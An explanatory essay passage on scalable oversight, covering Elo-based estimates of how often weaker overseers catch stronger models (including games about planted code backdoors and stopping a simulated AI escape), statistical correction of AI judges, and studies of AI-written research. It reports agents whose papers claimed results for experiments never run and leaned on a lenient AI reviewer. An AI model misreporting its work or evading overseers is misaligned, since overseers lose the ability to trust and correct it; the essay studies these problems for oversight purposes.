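Help from AI can also come from a weaker model that developers trust more than the system under review. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works as the system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. As in chess, each player got an Elo rating, and an overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

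$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers then related skill in each game to the models' general strength, using their ratings on Chatbot Arena. At a gap of 400 points, where people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers by about ten to one, the estimated chance of successful oversight was:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
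| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate scored far higher, but its 51.7% is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guessed between two debaters would be right half the time. The trend on questions from TruthfulQA is more encouraging, because stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But on another set of questions, stronger judges gained little.

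These figures allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general strength, and each extra point of general strength is worth one point in the game. Against a system 400 points stronger, it is 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With one model in between, each overseer is 100 points ahead and succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed with probability

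$$0.64^2 \approx 0.41.$$

Four smaller steps would each succeed 76% of the time, but all four would succeed together only 33% of the time. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, so there is a best number of steps, which here is two.

No people took part in these games, so the percentages can't be applied to a panel of doctors. The tasks were also artificial. The planted flaws only had to get past automatic tests, and Engels and colleagues say the flaws were often obvious to humans. Still, the experiments cast doubt on whether developers can keep using the same trusted model as a critic while the system it criticises improves.

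### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

Developers already let AI give many verdicts by itself. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), they turned to LLM judges because human labelling is slow, costly and inconsistent, and they now use the verdicts to compare models, filter training data and provide rewards during training. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb.

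A small set of human labels allows a better correction. The AI judges all $N$ answers, and people also judge a random sample of $n$ of them. If $f$ is the AI's verdict and $h$ the human one, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - f_j).$$

Prediction-powered estimation takes the AI's average score over all the answers and adds the average human-minus-AI difference on a sample that people also judged. If the AI passes 90% of 10,000 answers, and people pass 6 percentage points fewer than the AI does on a sample of 200, the estimated human pass rate for all 10,000 is $90 - 6 = 84\%$.

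Suppose that, among those 200 answers, people rejected 15 that the AI had passed and passed 3 that it had rejected. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 4.1 percentage points. With the 200 human labels alone, the margin would be about 5.1 points, and the panel would need about 305 labels to reduce it to 4.1. Using the AI's 10,000 verdicts therefore saves the panel about a third of the labeling.

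The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it is only as good as they are. The sample must be random and the judge must stay the same throughout, so developers also need the checks for a changed judge described earlier. Even then, the method corrects the average, not individual verdicts. In this example, the AI agrees with people on 91% of answers, yet it passes 15 of the 32 that people reject. The developers would know that about 84% of the answers were acceptable, but not which of the 9,000 passed answers were bad.

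In a self-improvement loop, developers can use the corrected average to compare two versions, but a model trained on the judge's individual verdicts is still rewarded for the bad answers the judge passes. The average also doesn't help detect rare dangers, because if one answer in a thousand is seriously wrong, a sample of 200 probably contains none.

### Why the saving has a limit

Better statistics can't remove the need for human labels when evaluating frontier models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner et al., 2025) proves that if an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical method for correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller.

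Even with unlimited AI verdicts and the best possible weighting, the share of human labels saved is at most $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. Two equally accurate judges can save different shares. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and each judge gives 90 correct verdicts. A judge that rejects all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones can save 44% of the labels. A judge that passes 5 bad answers and rejects 5 good ones can save only 20%.

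The limit didn't apply in the earlier example because the judge was more accurate than the system, at 91% against 84%. It will apply if the system improves to 95% and the judge stays the same. When a loop works well, the system therefore tends to become more accurate than its judge, unless the developers improve the judge too.

Halving the number of human labels may not be enough. If the two versions answer different questions, developers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 84% to 85% would need around 20,000 human labels for each version. Half of that is 10,000 labels per version, which would take nearly 1,700 hours of reading at ten minutes each.

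The limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the system, so it doesn't always apply. A judge with a search engine, a set of tests or more time than the system had may be much more accurate than the system. Giving the judge such advantages is probably a better way to save human work than refining the formula.

### When the judge shares the system's mistakes

A self-improvement loop can look successful because its AI judge misses the same mistakes that the system makes. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. Suppose the system makes 100 kinds of mistake, and a judge built from the same model can't detect 60 of them. The loop removes the 40 kinds that the judge can detect. The other 60 remain, and further rounds won't target them because the judge never flags them.

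Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying. In response, researchers have connected most newer systems to an external source of feedback, such as a search engine or a program that runs the model's code.

Using a model from another company as the judge may help, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors were related, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical errors). Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people paired with a model scored 0.41. Someone who always knew which source to believe would reach 78.1–79.1% accuracy with a person and a model, compared with 74.9% with the two models. People were less accurate on average, but their judgements added more new information.

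Shared errors can also enter through the reference labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of 54 test cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge came from one family of models. The paper lists the model-generated labels and the single model family as weaknesses, since agreement with the reference on most cases means agreement with another model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly warn in *EvalSafetyGap* about using AI to evaluate AI without anchoring the results to human judgements or real tasks.

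The same issue affects a prominent measure of self-improvement. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, by its R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. A constant bias could hardly produce such a large rise, but the raters' standard for "leading" could have shifted between those months. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the work from both months and applying the correction above.

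### A loop that stopped trusting its own score

A loop can sometimes detect that its measure has failed. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that improves the training of a 30-billion-parameter language model. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents tried different training recipes, and another agent used their results to write the search plan for the next round. No person intervened between the set-up and the final submission.

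The system had an internal score and a score from the public leaderboard of a reasoning competition run by NVIDIA. At first, recipes that raised the internal score also raised the leaderboard score. Then some recipes pushed the internal score to a record 0.93–0.94, largely by improving the model's weakest subject, equations, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84–0.85. The system then changed its search plan to look for recipes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Its final model scored 0.86 on the leaderboard, just behind the best human entry's 0.87.

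This is good evidence that AI can notice a misleading measure and act on it. But people had instructed the system, through rules it could read but not change, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and any gap between the two scores as a warning. The system worked out where its internal score had gone wrong by comparing it with the external leaderboard. It also consulted the leaderboard in every round, so its final score may partly reflect luck in choosing recipes that suited those particular questions. The health system has no such leaderboard for checking whether a new answer about fever is true and complete, unless a panel makes one.

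AI systems that do alignment research need an outside score too. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents work in parallel on ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents are scored automatically on the trained model's performance, and that they did better than a limited human baseline. No panel has to grade each attempt. But the agents are given their research goal and the measure for it, and much alignment research consists of working out what to measure.

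### AI-written research under human review

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when there is no such measure. They gave AI agents the central questions of two AI papers that weren't yet public, along with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for the model. They then asked those papers' authors to grade the results. The agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed nearly all the engineering unaided, but the graders gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

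AI reviewers had also read the drafts. The most lenient tool recommended accepting some early versions, and the agents cited this in their final reports. But the agents' own reviewer, a separate copy that saw only the paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws that the experts later raised, but listed them among numerous small complaints. The agents treated all of these as equally important and added caveats when they should have started again.

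The experts overruled one AI reviewer and agreed with another, stricter one. Since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether the stricter reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad or would reject any paper. The experts may also have graded more harshly because they knew AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions using their own approaches, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor.

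In a larger test, the verdict depended heavily on what the reviewer could see. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ResearchArena, in which three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to ICLR, a leading conference, an average of 5.42, so Claude Code's papers seemed as good as the human ones.

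Other AI reviewers then read the papers along with the code and experiment logs, and the three agents' average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its files. They found that the paper didn't match the experiments in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some papers reported results for comparisons the agent had never run. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference.

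Much of the correction therefore came from giving the AI reviewers better evidence, and the rest came from people. Even when they could see the code, the AI reviewers gave credit for candidly reporting negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. The human inspectors had read the AI reviews first, so the study can't show what they would have found without them.

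The AI reviewer that saw only the papers was also poor at separating good human work from bad. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points for human reviewers. That comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. But when the researchers converted the AI's reviews into decisions, it accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

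The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which combines five AI reviews of each paper, did better. It matched ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On this measure, ResearchArena's reviewer would score 62%, since it accepted 76% of the accepted papers and rejected 48% of the others. These tests used papers from a human conference, and work by an AI that can invent convincing results may need closer inspection.

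### Does the bottleneck disappear or move?

One argument that AI will remove the human bottleneck is that AI judges don't have to be perfect, only better than human reviewers, who are slow, get tired and apply varying standards. Kirgis and colleagues describe an experiment in which two committees of a leading AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini beat majority votes of lay raters by 19 points. Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught some bugs that the company's engineers missed.

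Human work also doesn't have to grow with the amount of output. In the example with the 84% estimate, 200 human labels give a margin of error of about 4.1 points for 10,000 answers and almost the same margin for a million, so the human effort per answer falls by a factor of 100. AI judges are improving as well, and each advance can make the next judge better, as it did for the proof verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. On this view, people will end up checking a small sample, which will eventually matter so little that developers can drop it.

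Handing judging to AI may only move the bottleneck, because people still have to label that sample. Every new version, topic and judge needs fresh labels, so a loop that produces versions faster also needs labels faster. The labels also become harder to make. Early on, a lay reader can spot many of the system's errors, but later errors may take a specialist an hour to find. By then the AI judge may be no more accurate than the system it judges, in which case it can save at most half of those specialist labels.

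*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes publishing research in a form that software can check, so that experts no longer have to confirm that the code runs or that a table supports a claim. The explicit aim is to let them spend their time judging whether the work is important, new and in good taste. Reviewers would have much less to do, but the most experienced would still have more work than they could handle.

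Chen and colleagues similarly divide the human part of AI research into verifying results and choosing what deserves evaluation at all. Better evaluators can take over more and more of the verification. The paper's ranking of signals, from proof checkers down to self-assessment, does not cover the choice of what to evaluate. SAHOO's monitor, for instance, applied its threshold automatically, but experts had first decided what counted as drift.

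The first case is already strong for code with good tests and for formal proofs, because the judge can be far more reliable than the system it judges. For truthfulness, the second case fits the evidence better. AI can find sources, flag suspicious claims and estimate averages, which lets people evaluate more in each hour. But people correct fewer of an AI's errors after seeing its answers, two AI models share more errors with each other than either shares with people, and the best correction still needs human labels. The ten health reviewers could reasonably let AI read most of the 100,000 answers each week, but they would still need to decide what it should look for and judge a random sample before seeing its verdicts.
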